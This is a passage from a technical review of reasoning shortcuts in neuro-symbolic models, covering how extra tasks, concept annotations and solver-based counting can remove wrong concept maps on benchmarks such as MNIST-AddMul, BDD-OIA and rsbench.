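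Most evidence on how such conflicts affect concepts comes from adding other kinds of loss rather than other tasks. Marconato and colleagues added the reconstruction penalty, which trains a network to redraw its input from the concepts, to Logic Tensor Networks that were learning sums from a restricted set of digit pairs. The F1 score for labels fell from 98.1 to 76.3, and the score for concepts stayed near zero. With DeepProbLog, the label score fell by about five points, and the concepts did not improve either. With the Semantic Loss, the label score did not fall, which the researchers think is because a separate part of its network predicts the labels.

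Bortolotti and colleagues also found it hard to train on labels and concept annotations together, so they first trained their models on the annotated concepts alone and added the label loss later.

On BDD-OIA, a set of real driving images with 21 concepts and four possible actions, annotations improved the concepts at some cost to the labels. Marconato and colleagues compared three ways of training DeepProbLog:

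| Training signal | F1 for labels | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Labels and concept annotations | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concept annotations only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Training on annotations alone produced almost the same concept scores as training with both losses. If the two losses had been competing strongly, annotations alone should have produced better concepts, so competition during training is probably not the main reason for the lower label score.

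Part of the problem comes from the annotations. For many images in which the car could turn left, annotators had marked the concepts needed for that action as absent. No concept map can match these annotations and also produce the correct labels, so even perfect training would end in a compromise between the two.

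## What have experiments found?

Marconato and colleagues tested joint training directly in their 2023 paper, in a small experiment that they call MNIST-AddMul. The images show the digit pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3, for which the sums and products together leave only the correct reading. A per-object extractor reads each digit, and the training set has 1,680 examples. The researchers trained networks from three model families on the sums, on the products and on both, and averaged the F1 scores over ten runs:

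| Training labels | DeepProbLog, labels | DeepProbLog, concepts | Semantic Loss, labels | Semantic Loss, concepts | Logic Tensor Networks, labels | Logic Tensor Networks, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 68.1 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 |
| Products | 100.0 | 37.6 | 100.0 | 76.1 | 98.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 |

With both tasks, all three families read the digits almost perfectly.

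Training on products alone does not determine how a network reads a 2. The networks trained with the Semantic Loss and the Logic Tensor Networks never read a 2 correctly, and their scores of 76 and 78 are roughly what three correct digits out of four would give. DeepProbLog read only the 0 correctly. Its concept score had a standard deviation of just 0.2 points over the ten runs, although 20 ways of reading the digits fit the products. Training seems to favour particular shortcuts, so a developer cannot judge how likely a network is to learn a wrong reading from the number of readings that fit.

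The zeros in the first row are harder to interpret. The one shortcut that fits all three sums misreads all four digits, so a network that learned it would score 0 on concepts. But DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks scored only about 68 on labels, so they had not reached that shortcut or any other optimum. A network that predicts two of the three sums correctly and always misses the third would score about 67 on labels. The Semantic Loss networks predicted the sums correctly, but a separate part of each network produces the labels, so a high label score does not prove that the digits they predict add up to those sums.

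For two of the three families, adding the products removed a shortcut and also helped the networks fit sums they had failed to fit before. The experiment cannot separate these two effects.

The experiment also tests an easy case. Only four digits occur, and the researchers had worked out beforehand that the second task would remove the shortcut. They did not try a second task that removes only some shortcuts, or none, so the experiment does not show whether concept quality depends on the number of maps that remain. Their extractor also suits the task because it reads each digit separately. If it had read the two digits together, eight maps would have fitted both tasks. The result shows that training can find the intended concepts when no others fit. The code is public on GitHub.

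### Four driving actions from one image

The same paper reports a much harder test on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving images with several labels per image. The training set has about 16,000 images, and for each one the model derives four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right) from 21 yes/no concepts. Marconato and colleagues used only DeepProbLog here because it is the only one of the three families that guarantees the predicted actions satisfy the rules.

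The concept F1 was 39.4 without concept annotations and 60.5 with them, so predicting four actions together was not enough to teach the network the right concepts.

The rules explain much of this. Nine concepts, such as a green light, a red light or a person on the road, determine whether the car moves forward or stops. Six other concepts determine whether it can turn left, and the remaining six determine whether it can turn right. Because these groups don't overlap, the labels for turning left provide no information about whether the network has confused a pedestrian with a red light. In MNIST-AddMul, by contrast, the sum and the product both depend on the same two digits.

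The label-list test for whole-input extractors shows how much ambiguity remains. According to Marconato and colleagues, the rules allow 288 combinations of the nine concepts for moving and stopping, and there are 64 combinations for each turning direction. That makes

288 × 64 × 64 = 1,179,648

concept vectors. Moving and stopping have three possible outcomes (go, stop or neither) and each turn has two, so there are only 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 different lists of labels. One list, "stop, no left turn, no right turn", covers 280 × 57 × 57 = 909,720 vectors, or 77% of the total. Even when Marconato and colleagues counted the three groups separately, which leaves out every shortcut that mixes them, they arrived at a number of fitting maps with 904 digits.

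For some combinations of actions, DeepProbLog gave every training image the same concept vector, whatever the image showed. Adding a penalty that favors spreading predictions over all concept values raised the concept score from 39.4 to 48.1 and the label score from 71.4 to 72.1, but many images still shared the same few concept vectors.

Shortcuts explain only part of the gap between 39.4 and a perfect score. DeepProbLog reached 61.7 with both annotations and the penalty, and a model that learns its final rule from data and also trains on the annotations reached 62.1. Scores level off at around 60 even when the network sees the correct concepts in training, probably because the annotations for left turns are faulty and the images are difficult. Annotations recover about 21 of the missing points, which are the points that better tasks might also recover.

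Marconato and colleagues did not train a model on just one of the four actions, so it is unclear whether the other three helped. Comparing BDD-OIA with MNIST-AddMul also does not isolate the effect of overlapping rules, because BDD-OIA has real images and imperfect annotations, and its extractor computes all 21 concepts together from an object detector's features.

In the overview by Marconato and colleagues, a table of remedies lists training on several tasks as preventing all shortcuts in arithmetic problems. The remainder tasks that He and Li combined are also arithmetic. For three other benchmarks, which use geometric figures, rendered objects and BDD-OIA's driving scenes, the table has a question mark to show that nobody has evaluated the remedy.

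### Benchmarks with several outputs

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced the rsbench benchmarks. Three of the tasks, BDD-OIA, MNMath and SDD-OIA, have several labels for each image.

In MNMath, an image shows a row of digits, and the labels are the results of several equations. One example has the digits 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first label is twice the first digit plus the second, which gives 6, and the second label is the sum of the last two digits, which gives 7. For a per-object extractor trained on this example, the first equation becomes

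3 × α(2) = 6,

so the network must read a 2 correctly. But the second equation contains no 2, and it leaves eight ways to read the 3 and the 4, including swapping them. As in BDD-OIA, the two outputs do not constrain each other. A third equation that adds the second and third digits would link them. It would give 2 + α(3) = 5, which fixes the 3, and the sum of the last two digits would then fix the 4.

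MNMath would suit an experiment that adds tasks one by one, because developers can choose the number of equations, the number of digits in each and the operations. Bortolotti and colleagues used other tasks for their main experiments, and of these only SDD-OIA had several outputs.

SDD-OIA is a synthetic version of BDD-OIA, with the same actions, concepts and rules but computer-generated traffic scenes. Because the researchers controlled what each scene contained, they could also test the networks under changed rules, for which they chose the ambulance's emergency rules. The table gives averages over ten runs, with F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. "Collapse" measures roughly what share of the concept combinations a model never outputs.

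| Model | Labels | Concepts | Collapse | Labels under emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 86% | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 81% | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 60 | 61 | 68% | 45 |

DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks trained only on the four actions. They predicted the actions fairly well but used fewer than one in five of the available concept combinations. Besides the actions, the bottleneck model received annotations of nine important concepts on about 700 examples. It predicted concepts better but actions worse, which Bortolotti and colleagues attribute to its final layer being too simple for these rules.

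The concept scores of 46 and 49 may be worse than they look, because F1 scores of this kind normally average the results for "present" and "absent". If a concept appears in one image out of ten, a network that always answers "absent" scores about 47.

Under the emergency rules, DeepProbLog lost 18 points and Logic Tensor Networks lost 10, which confirms that poor concepts do harm when the rules change. However, the researchers used the emergency rules only to test the networks. Training on the ordinary and emergency rules together would have been the driving counterpart of MNIST-AddMul, since both sets of rules depend on the same red lights and pedestrians.

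### Adding equations one at a time

The experiment by Takemura and Inoue with the digits 0 to 4 does vary the number of constraints. Going from four sums to five reduces the number of readings that fit from three to one. Strictly speaking, this adds new combinations of digits under the same rule of addition instead of adding a new task. But the effect in theory is the same, because fewer readings fit. Each system trained on 10,000 examples for five passes, and the results are averages over ten runs:

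| System | Digit accuracy, four sums (three readings fit) | Digit accuracy, five sums (one reading fits) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepStochLog | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| NeurASP, compact rules | 41.0% | 41.1% |
| NeurASP, listed pairs | 41.1% | 97.4% |
| Matrix method | 41.1% | 68.3% |

The fifth sum removes every shortcut, yet only two of the seven systems improved.

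Both shortcuts that fit the four sums read 0 and 1 correctly but misread 2, 3 and 4. Zeros and ones make up about 41% of the MNIST test images of these five digits, so a network that learned either shortcut would score about 41%. Judging by their scores, both versions of NeurASP and the matrix method seem to have learned a shortcut from the four sums in practically every run. With five sums, the compact version of NeurASP still scored 41%, although the shortcut no longer fitted the labels.

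Zeros alone make up 19.1% of the images. Logic Tensor Networks and the Semantic Loss networks probably classified only the zeros correctly, for instance by predicting 0 for every image. A network that fitted the four sums would also classify the ones correctly, so these networks had failed to fit their training data, as had DeepProbLog and DeepStochLog. Such networks have not learned a reasoning shortcut in the strict sense, and the guarantee of joint training does not apply to them.

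DeepProbLog's score of 0.2% is hard to reconcile with its near-perfect result on MNIST-AddMul, where it also had to learn a few digits from a handful of pairs. The score stayed at 0.2% when Takemura and Inoue added two more sums. Something in this set-up may be the cause, since DeepProbLog was among the better systems in another experiment in the same paper.

That experiment varied how much information the label gives about the digits. The label was the remainder when the sum of two digits is divided by k, for each k from 2 to 10, and the training sets ranged from 100 to 25,600 examples. When k was between 2 and 5, all the systems struggled to recognise the digits. For somewhat larger k, most of them improved as the training set grew. This agrees with the earlier counts of valid readings, which fall steeply from k = 2 to k = 4. A label with more possible values has the same effect on the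 count as several coarser labels together, but the experiment did not combine tasks.

A few labelled images can also produce a jump of this size, without extra constraints. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* kept the rule of addition and the training pairs fixed and supplied one labelled image of each digit. On a data set that pairs even digits with even and odd with odd, its method recognised 96% of digits, compared with 27% for a related method without labelled images.

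### Agents and language models

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, offers many natural families of tasks. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues describe a game in which the agent must reach a pickaxe and a gem before a door while avoiding lava. The agent can collect the pickaxe and gem in either order, so its network can mistake each for the other and still earn the full reward. Umili and colleagues (2024) found very large numbers of such shortcuts in the rules that researchers commonly use for this type of task. According to the overview, these swaps do no harm in a single task but can harm transfer to others. A second task that required the pickaxe first would expose this swap, but Marconato and colleagues leave the study of shortcuts in agents trained on several tasks to future research.

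According to the overview, pre-training on very large and varied data should give language models and other foundation models some of the effect of joint training. A model trained to match millions of images to their captions probably has to keep colour and shape apart, because some captions depend on colour and others on shape. Pre-training may also act like concept supervision, since many captions name what an image shows.

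The evidence for this is mixed at best. The overview cites studies from 2025 in which models trained on images and text failed to identify some basic visual concepts. In the rsbench experiments, a classifier built on CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and captions, scored 90 on labels but only 43 on concepts on SDD-OIA. But the researchers had to infer its concepts from its internal activations, and Bortolotti and colleagues warn that this method adds noise, so the low score may understate what CLIP had learned.

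One finding about language models resembles reasoning shortcuts. According to the overview, Stein and colleagues (2025) prompted models to name concepts and write programs that use them to solve a task. Some of the programs were accurate even though their symbols did not match what they were supposed to describe. They call these "symbol hallucinations". But there was no fixed knowledge base, so the wrong solutions cannot be counted as they can for the driving rule.

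Jiang and Bansal (2019) studied questions that require two steps, such as finding the author of a book and then the author's birthplace. Models often found the answer by matching words in the question to words in the text, without taking both steps. The overview compares this to a joint reasoning shortcut, because the model may interpret every word correctly and still apply the wrong rule.

The closest parallel to joint training would be fine-tuning a language model on several families of logical rules, such as negation and implication. The overview reports no experiment that does this and then measures what the model's concepts mean. Accuracy on new logic problems would not measure this, because a text problem usually states its facts in words. Deriving "stop" from the sentence "there is a pedestrian" shows that a model can apply the rule, but not that it can recognise a pedestrian in an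 image.

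## How can a useful extra task be chosen before training?

In the experiment with sums and products, the clearest success of joint training, the researchers had worked out the second task's effect in advance. Developers can do the same for any candidate task if they know the rules, the combinations of concepts that will occur in the training data, and the type of extractor. They don't need images or a trained network, so they can compare a dozen candidate tasks before paying for new labels.

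### Two examples by hand

The toy data set in the overview by Marconato and colleagues has the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2). A per-object extractor can fit their sums in 60 ways. The table shows how this count changes when other tasks are added. These counts come from solving the equations, not from a published paper.

| Tasks | Readings of 4 and 5 | Readings of 3 and 2 | Fitting maps |
|---|---|---|---|
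| Sum | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Sum, "is the first digit larger?" | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Sum, "is the first digit even?" | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Sum and both questions | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Sum, product | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum, product and either question | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum, first digit minus second | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two yes/no questions look equally useful, since each leaves 15 maps. Together they still leave six, because they exclude many of the same maps. Once the product is included, though, either question is enough. The sum and product leave only swaps within a pair, and either question rules these out because each pair has one larger digit and one even digit.

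The benchmark MNIST-EvenOdd is bigger but still solvable by hand. Its training data contain eight sums:

0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12,

1 + 5 = 6, 1 + 9 = 10, 3 + 7 = 10, 3 + 9 = 12.

The even equations are the four from the continual-learning benchmark, which a per-object extractor can fit in six ways. The odd equations are the same as the even ones, with 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3 in place of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Both halves therefore allow the same six readings:

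| Reading | 0 or 5 | 2 or 7 | 4 or 9 | 6 or 1 | 8 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| E | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| F | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Reading A is correct for the even digits, and reading F is correct for the odd ones. The two halves have no digit in common, so 6 × 6 = 36 maps fit. Excluding the identity leaves 35, which matches the number of shortcuts that Takemura and colleagues counted. The one shortcut that satisfies their one-to-one rule must be the map that uses F for the even digits and A for the odd ones, because every other shortcut repeats a value.

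The appendix to the 2023 paper that proved the result on joint training gives 7 × 7 = 49 maps instead. This count excludes maps that read an 8 as 3, although reading F does so. It also includes maps that read an 8 as 2 or 9, which would force the values of other digits outside 0 to 9.

Checking a candidate task takes a minute or two once the six readings are written out. The table assumes that the digits of each pair appear in the order given above.

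| Extra task | Even readings left | Odd readings left | Fitting maps | Shortcuts excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the first digit even? | A, C, E | B, D, F | 9 | 27 |
| Is the first digit larger? | A, B | D, E, F | 6 | 30 |
| Is one of the digits 0? | A | B, C, D, E, F | 5 | 31 |
| Product | A | F | 1 | 35 |

The product is the only task in the table that leaves just the identity. Two of its eight labels are enough, because only reading A gives 0 × 6 = 0 and only reading F gives 1 × 9 = 9.

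### Choosing tasks as a covering problem

A shortcut survives joint training only if it fits every task, so one task that it doesn't fit is enough to remove it. The developer therefore needs a group of tasks, preferably small, that together exclude every shortcut of the original task. This is the set-cover problem: given a collection of sets, find the fewest that together contain every element. Here the elements are the shortcuts, and each set contains the shortcuts that one candidate task excludes.

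A developer can start by checking whether all the candidate tasks together are enough. Suppose product labels are too expensive for MNIST-EvenOdd, and the developer is considering only the three yes/no questions. Together, the three questions leave only reading A for the even digits but both D and F for the odd ones, so no selection from this list is enough.

The surviving shortcut can also be used to choose an extra task. Under reading D, the network reads both 1 and 5 as 3, so adding the question "are the two digits equal?" would exclude that reading. The correct answer is "no" for all eight training pairs, so the labels take no effort to collect. A label that never varies can still remove shortcuts, because some wrong readings imply a different answer.

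When several selections would work, a simple procedure usually finds a good one:

1. List all the shortcuts that fit the original task.
2. Choose the candidate that excludes the most shortcuts on the list, and cross those off.
3. Repeat step 2 until the list is empty or no candidate excludes anything more.

This is the greedy algorithm for set cover. With the four yes/no questions for MNIST-EvenOdd, it starts with "is one of the digits 0?", which reduces the 35 shortcuts to four. These all read the even digits correctly and use B, C, D or E for the odd ones. "Are the two digits equal?" excludes three of them, and "is the first digit even?" excludes the last. Three questions are the minimum, since no two of the four exclude all 35 shortcuts.

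The greedy algorithm doesn't always find the smallest selection, but it has a well-known guarantee. Suppose there are n shortcuts at the start and the smallest selection that excludes them all has m tasks. At every step, those m tasks together exclude all the remaining shortcuts, so at least one task excludes at least 1/m of them. The greedy choice excludes at least as many. After t choices, fewer than n × e^(−t/m) shortcuts remain, so none are left once t reaches m × ln n. The algorithm therefore needs at most m × ln n tasks, rounded up. With 35 shortcuts and m = 3, the guarantee is 11 tasks, far more than the three it used.

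On the toy data, the greedy algorithm can choose more tasks than necessary. Suppose the candidates are the product of both pairs, the first digit minus the second for the pair 4 and 5 only, and the same difference for the pair 3 and 2 only. They exclude 56, 54 and 50 of the 59 shortcuts, respectively. The algorithm takes the product first because it excludes the most, and then needs both differences to exclude the remaining swaps, although the two differences alone would have excluded all 59 shortcuts.

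Taking the number of labels into account avoids the mistake in this case. If the two pairs are equally common, each difference needs labels for only half of the images. A developer who always chooses the task with the most exclusions per label will choose the two differences and then stop. A similar logarithmic guarantee applies to the total number of labels.

### Covering pairs instead of maps

A whole-input extractor usually has far too many possible shortcuts to list. With full support, however, the tasks only need to give every concept vector a different list of labels. The developer can therefore list pairs of concept vectors instead of shortcuts, and look for tasks such that, for every pair, at least one task gives the two vectors different labels.

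Under the driving rule, this replaces 26 shortcuts with the three possible pairs of the three "stop" scenes. The ambulance's rule and the alarm's rule each separate two of these pairs, and together they separate all three.

For the sum of two digits, 285 pairs of vectors share a label. The same greedy algorithm works on this list:

| Extra task | Pairs separated | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| Is the first digit larger? | 165 | 120 |
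| Product | 240 | 45 |
| First digit minus second | 285 | 0 |

The comparison separates all 45 pairs that the product leaves unseparated. The shorter list also improves the greedy guarantee, because ln 285 is about 5.7, while the logarithm of the number of shortcuts is about 181.

### Counting shortcuts with software

Most real tasks have too many concepts to do this by hand. The rsbench collection by Bortolotti and colleagues includes a program called countrss that turns the counting into a logic problem. It represents a concept map as a grid of zeros and ones, with a column for each true concept value and a row for each value the network can output. A 1 means that the network outputs the row's value when the column's value is the true one.

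The program then writes a logical formula requiring that each column contain exactly one 1 and that the network's outputs give the correct label for every concept vector in the training data. Developers can add conditions, for instance that the extractor reads each object separately or that some concepts have annotations. Each solution of the formula is a concept map that fits. A model counter, a program that counts the solutions of logical formulas, then finds the total exactly or, for harder tasks, approximately.

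Bortolotti and colleagues demonstrate the program on two tasks that each assign a 0/1 label to three bits. In one task the label is 1 if all three bits are 1, and in the other the label is the parity of the bits.

| Training data | "All three are 1" | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| One example with label 1 | 48 | 192 |
| One example with label 0 | 336 | 192 |

The paper calls these numbers of shortcuts, but they include the identity. They are also much lower than the 65,536 maps that a whole-input extractor could use to fit parity. The counts match an extractor in which each output depends on a different input bit and can copy it, flip it, or ignore it by always giving 0 or always giving 1. There are 3! × 4³ = 384 such maps. A developer who plans to use a less restricted extractor would have to relax these conditions, or the count would be far too low.

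The single-task totals partly show which extra tasks would help. The six maps that fit "all three are 1" are the six ways of reordering the bits. Reordering never changes parity, so adding a parity label to this task would remove none of them. Adding "all three are 1" to a network that already trains on parity, however, reduces 24 maps to six. Of those six, a question that treats the bits differently, such as "is the first bit 1 and the second bit 0?", would leave only the identity.

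The program works for every task in rsbench except BDD-OIA, which does not meet the assumptions behind the count. Tasks with many concept combinations are also a problem. Takemura and colleagues point out that the full Kandinsky task has 18 concepts with three values each, or about 387 million combinations.

### Searching for one other solution

A developer who only wants to know whether any shortcut remains doesn't need the total. Takemura and colleagues answer this question with answer set programming, in which a person describes what a valid solution looks like and a solver searches for one. Their procedure has four steps:

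1. Declare the network's outputs and their possible values, and give each output exactly one value. An optional rule says that each value occurs only once.
2. Write each training constraint as a prohibition. For example, if images of 0 and 3 must add up to 3, the program forbids any solution in which their values add up to something else.
3. Check that the intended map satisfies all the constraints, then forbid that map as well.
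4. Ask the solver for a solution.

The solver either proves that the intended map is the only one that fits or returns a shortcut. To test a candidate task, the developer adds its constraints in step 2 and runs the program again.

On the eight rsbench tasks that Takemura and colleagues tried, searching for up to 10,000 solutions took between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds. For the driving tasks and the tasks with geometric objects, they used only two to eight hand-made examples per task. If a few examples leave no shortcut, the full training set leaves none either, but a shortcut that remains with a few examples may be ruled out by the full set.

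For a whole-input extractor with full support, the developer can use a simpler check and have the solver search for two different concept vectors with the same labels on every task. With the car's and the ambulance's rules, the solver would find a pedestrian with a red light and a pedestrian without one. The next task then has to distinguish these two cases.

The same methods can check the choice of training examples. In an additional experiment, Bortolotti and colleagues used images with eight digits and two yes/no labels: whether the first two digits have the same sum as the next two, and whether the fifth and sixth digits have the same product as the last two. They expected many shortcuts, because a network that reads every digit as 4 makes both equations true.

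Whether that reading fits depends on the examples. If the training data contain all the true equations and no false ones, sums such as 0 + 2 = 1 + 1 require equal steps between the values of consecutive digits, so the step must be 1, −1 or 0. That leaves 12 maps: the identity, the reversal that turns each digit x into 9 − x, and ten maps that give every digit the same value. The products exclude only the reversal, since 0 × 1 = 0 × 2 would become the false equation 9 × 8 = 9 × 7. If the data also include false equations, the ten constant maps also fail, leaving only the identity.

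DeepProbLog recognised 11% of the digits in this experiment, about as many as guessing would. Its label accuracy was 80%, which suggests that training had not reached any optimum.

### How hard these problems can get

The solver's speed on rsbench does not carry over to every possible task. Takemura and colleagues proved three results about the worst case:

- Deciding whether the intended map is the only one that fits is coNP-complete. It is easy to check a shortcut once someone has found it, but there is no known way to give a short proof of its absence in every case.
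- Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.
- Finding the smallest repair from a given list of constraints is NP-hard. No fast method can solve every case unless P = NP.

The proofs of the first two results use the same construction, which turns any logical formula into a task whose shortcuts correspond one to one to the formula's solutions. Each variable in the formula gets two network outputs and two concept values. The variable is true if the outputs take the values in the intended order and false if they swap them. An added rule requires every map other than the intended one to encode a solution of the formula. The intended map makes every variable true, so the construction adds a variable that must be false to keep that map from encoding a solution itself. The intended map is then unique exactly when the formula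 has no solution, and counting shortcuts means counting solutions.

The result on repairs comes from the set cover problem. It uses a task with no rules and a list of candidate constraints, each of which fixes the values of a group of outputs. Since no rule links the outputs, the developer has to fix every one directly. The smallest repair is therefore the smallest collection of constraints whose groups cover all the outputs.

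By the same argument, finding the smallest useful set of tasks is also NP-hard, because a task whose label lists the values of a few concepts fixes only those concepts. This hardly matters with ten candidates, since there are only 1,024 selections to try. The greedy algorithm is more useful when the list of candidates is long.

### Experiments with automatic repair

Takemura and colleagues also tested a procedure that removes shortcuts automatically. It uses the solver to find a remaining shortcut, picks an output that this shortcut gets wrong, fixes that output to its intended value, and repeats until no shortcut is left. The procedure doesn't look for the value that would exclude the most shortcuts, so the logarithmic guarantee for set cover does not apply to it, even though they call it greedy. They compared it with a random strategy, allowed different outputs to share a value, and gave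 each method up to 100 rounds.

| Task | Outputs | Values fixed, greedy | Values fixed, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (reduced) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 21 | failed |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | failed | 7.1 (in 80% of runs) |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | failed | failed |

The greedy procedure succeeded on six of the eight tasks. Its result for MNIST-EvenOdd matches the solution worked out by hand, in which one value determines the even digits and another the odd ones.

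The procedure's success on Kandinsky and BDD-OIA means little. It fixed all eight outputs for Kandinsky and all 21 for BDD-OIA, so it specified the whole intended map in each case. The rules did not determine any output from the others, but they were unlikely to with only two examples for Kandinsky and eight for BDD-OIA. A full training set might need fewer fixed values.

The two failures of the greedy procedure are hard to explain. Each round fixes the value of one output, and no later shortcut can get that output wrong. After at most eight rounds on CLE4EVR and 21 on SDD-OIA, every output would have its intended value and no shortcut could remain, so the procedure should finish. Takemura and colleagues say that each fixed value on SDD-OIA excludes too few maps, but this would not prevent the procedure from finishing within 21 rounds. The program they ran may have differed from the published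 algorithm.

All of these repairs set concept values, which in practice means annotating images, rather than designing or selecting tasks. A developer could adapt the procedure so that, when the solver returns a shortcut, they add a candidate task that the shortcut fails, instead of the correct value of one output. Takemura and colleagues did not test this version, which would need someone who knows the application to write a list of candidate tasks.

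## What do extra tasks cost compared with labelling the concepts?

A developer who has found a shortcut can remove it by adding a task or by annotating the concepts the shortcut gets wrong. Marconato and colleagues' overview describes both remedies as potentially very effective but expensive. Concept annotation mostly takes annotators' time to look at images. An extra task also requires collecting labels, but someone has to think of the task and write its rules as well, and training needs more computation.

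### What goes into the cost of a task

A developer first has to find a suitable task. In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues call extra tasks more practical than editing the rules, but warn that gathering or designing a set of related tasks may be impractical. The overview adds that there may be no obvious natural task that removes every shortcut. A developer can always invent a question such as "is the first digit even?", but unless the answer is already on record, someone has to look at the digit to supply it.

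Marconato and colleagues consider automating the search, with one program generating candidate rules and another counting the shortcuts each candidate leaves. They point out that this would need the true concepts, which developers rarely have, and could take a lot of computation. How to build extra tasks efficiently is still an open problem.

Each extra task also needs rules, and writing them takes expertise. Marconato and colleagues note that experts may not be available when a developer wants to add constraints. A language model could draft the rules, but the overview reports no test of this for extra tasks. The nearest evidence is the "symbol hallucinations" that Stein and colleagues found in model-written programs. Errors in a drafted rule should be easier to catch than errors in a trained network, because a person can read the rule and run it on scenes whose concepts are known.

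Each task also needs its own labels. If a person has to read two digits to work out their product, writing down the digits is less work and gives more information. Extra tasks save money when nobody has to inspect the images to get the labels. For example, a car's log records whether the driver braked. But such records may be noisy, since drivers may stop at only some yellow lights.

Extra tasks also add computation. Marconato and colleagues note that computing DeepProbLog's label probabilities exactly is intractable in general. DeepProbLog makes this practical with knowledge compilation, which translates the rules into a form that allows fast sums, but the translated rules can still become very large.

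The computation an extra task adds depends on which concepts it links. In the driving data set BDD-OIA, the rules divide the 21 concepts into separate groups of nine, six and six. If the network predicts each concept independently, a program can handle the groups separately and go through at most 2⁹ + 2⁶ + 2⁶ = 640 combinations instead of 2²¹ = 2,097,152. Suppose a new task depends on one concept from the group of nine and one from a group of six. With its own loss, the task adds only four combinations. A single loss for the conjunction of all rules would join the two groups, which together have up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations, so separate losses take less computation here.

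### How much information the labels must carry

For a whole-input extractor with full support, only the identity survives if every concept vector has its own list of labels. With N concept vectors and T tasks, where task t has m_t possible labels, this requires

log₂ m₁ + log₂ m₂ + … + log₂ m_T ≥ log₂ N.

A yes/no task adds one bit to the left side. The four yes/no actions in BDD-OIA can distinguish at most 16 cases, but the rules allow 1,179,648 combinations of its 21 concepts.

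By the same argument, at least 20 more yes/no tasks are needed. Of the allowed concept vectors, 909,720 share one list of labels, and the new tasks would have to give each of these a different list of answers. Nineteen tasks have only 524,288 possible lists. Labelling 20 tasks for the roughly 16,000 training images would take 320,000 new labels, compared with 336,000 for all 21 concepts, a saving of about 5% at best. There may be no saving, since annotators can also skip concepts that follow from others, such as a clear road when there is no obstacle.

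These figures assume that every allowed combination occurs in training. The training images contain at most 16,000 different combinations. Even if every image had a different combination, the bound would fall to 14 yes/no labels per image, including the existing ones. But the labels would not constrain how the network reads combinations missing from training.

When a set of tasks is sufficient, its labels carry as much information as full concept labels. No two concept vectors have the same list of task labels, so a developer can look up the concepts from the labels. In the driving example, the ambulance stops exactly when there is a pedestrian, so its label also records whether there is a pedestrian. There is a red light if the alarm sounds, or if the car stops while the ambulance goes. A developer with all three labels could compute both concepts and train the network on them directly,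 with no logic in the loss.

For a whole-input extractor, extra tasks therefore can't reduce the amount of information the labels must supply, only the cost of collecting it.

Annotating just a few combinations doesn't avoid this. An appendix to the 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues gives the number of maps that fit when some concept vectors are fully annotated. If n_y vectors have label y and v_y of them are annotated, the number is the product of n_y^(n_y − v_y) over all labels. Under the car's rule, annotating one, two or all three of the "stop" vectors leaves 9, 3 or 1 of the original 27 maps. For the sum of two digits, 98 of the 100 pairs need annotations, because only the sums 0 and 18 each come from a single pair.

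A per-object extractor needs much less information than a whole-input extractor, because the labels of different images constrain the same few values. Choosing one of the 10¹⁰ possible readings of ten digits takes about 33 bits, while choosing one of the 10²⁰⁰ maps of a whole-input extractor takes about 664.

### How few concept labels can be enough

A per-object extractor also needs fewer concept labels, because one labelled image of a 4 can determine the value the extractor assigns to every 4 in the data.

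Takemura and colleagues calculated how many such labels a developer needs. In their setting, the developer chooses a kind of image, and an annotator who makes no mistakes gives its value. Suppose there are r possible values and M one-to-one maps still fit the rules. Each answer has at most r possibilities, so q answers can distinguish at most r^q maps. The number of questions needed in the worst case is therefore at least

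log_r M, rounded up.

A lucky answer can rule out enough maps to end the questions sooner. The developer needs at most one question for each kind of image on which the remaining maps disagree, because the answers to all of these leave only one map.

In the four-digit example, where 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3, eight one-to-one maps fit these sums. The lower bound on the number of questions is therefore log₄ 8 = 1.5, which rounds up to two, and the upper bound is four. Asking for the value of an image of 0 leaves two maps, and then asking about an image of 1 leaves only one.

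Takemura and colleagues recommend always asking about the kind of image to which the remaining maps assign the most different values. Each question then removes at least one wrong map. Their method requires a list of the remaining maps, which can be far too long for a task like driving.

The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes an alternative called bears, which trains several extractors and encourages them to learn different shortcuts. The developer then requests labels for the concepts on which the extractors' predictions differ. This works better than choosing concepts by a single network's uncertainty, because networks with shortcuts often assign high confidence to wrong concepts. Five to ten extractors were enough in practice, but training them takes extra computation.

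### Two labels that should have been enough

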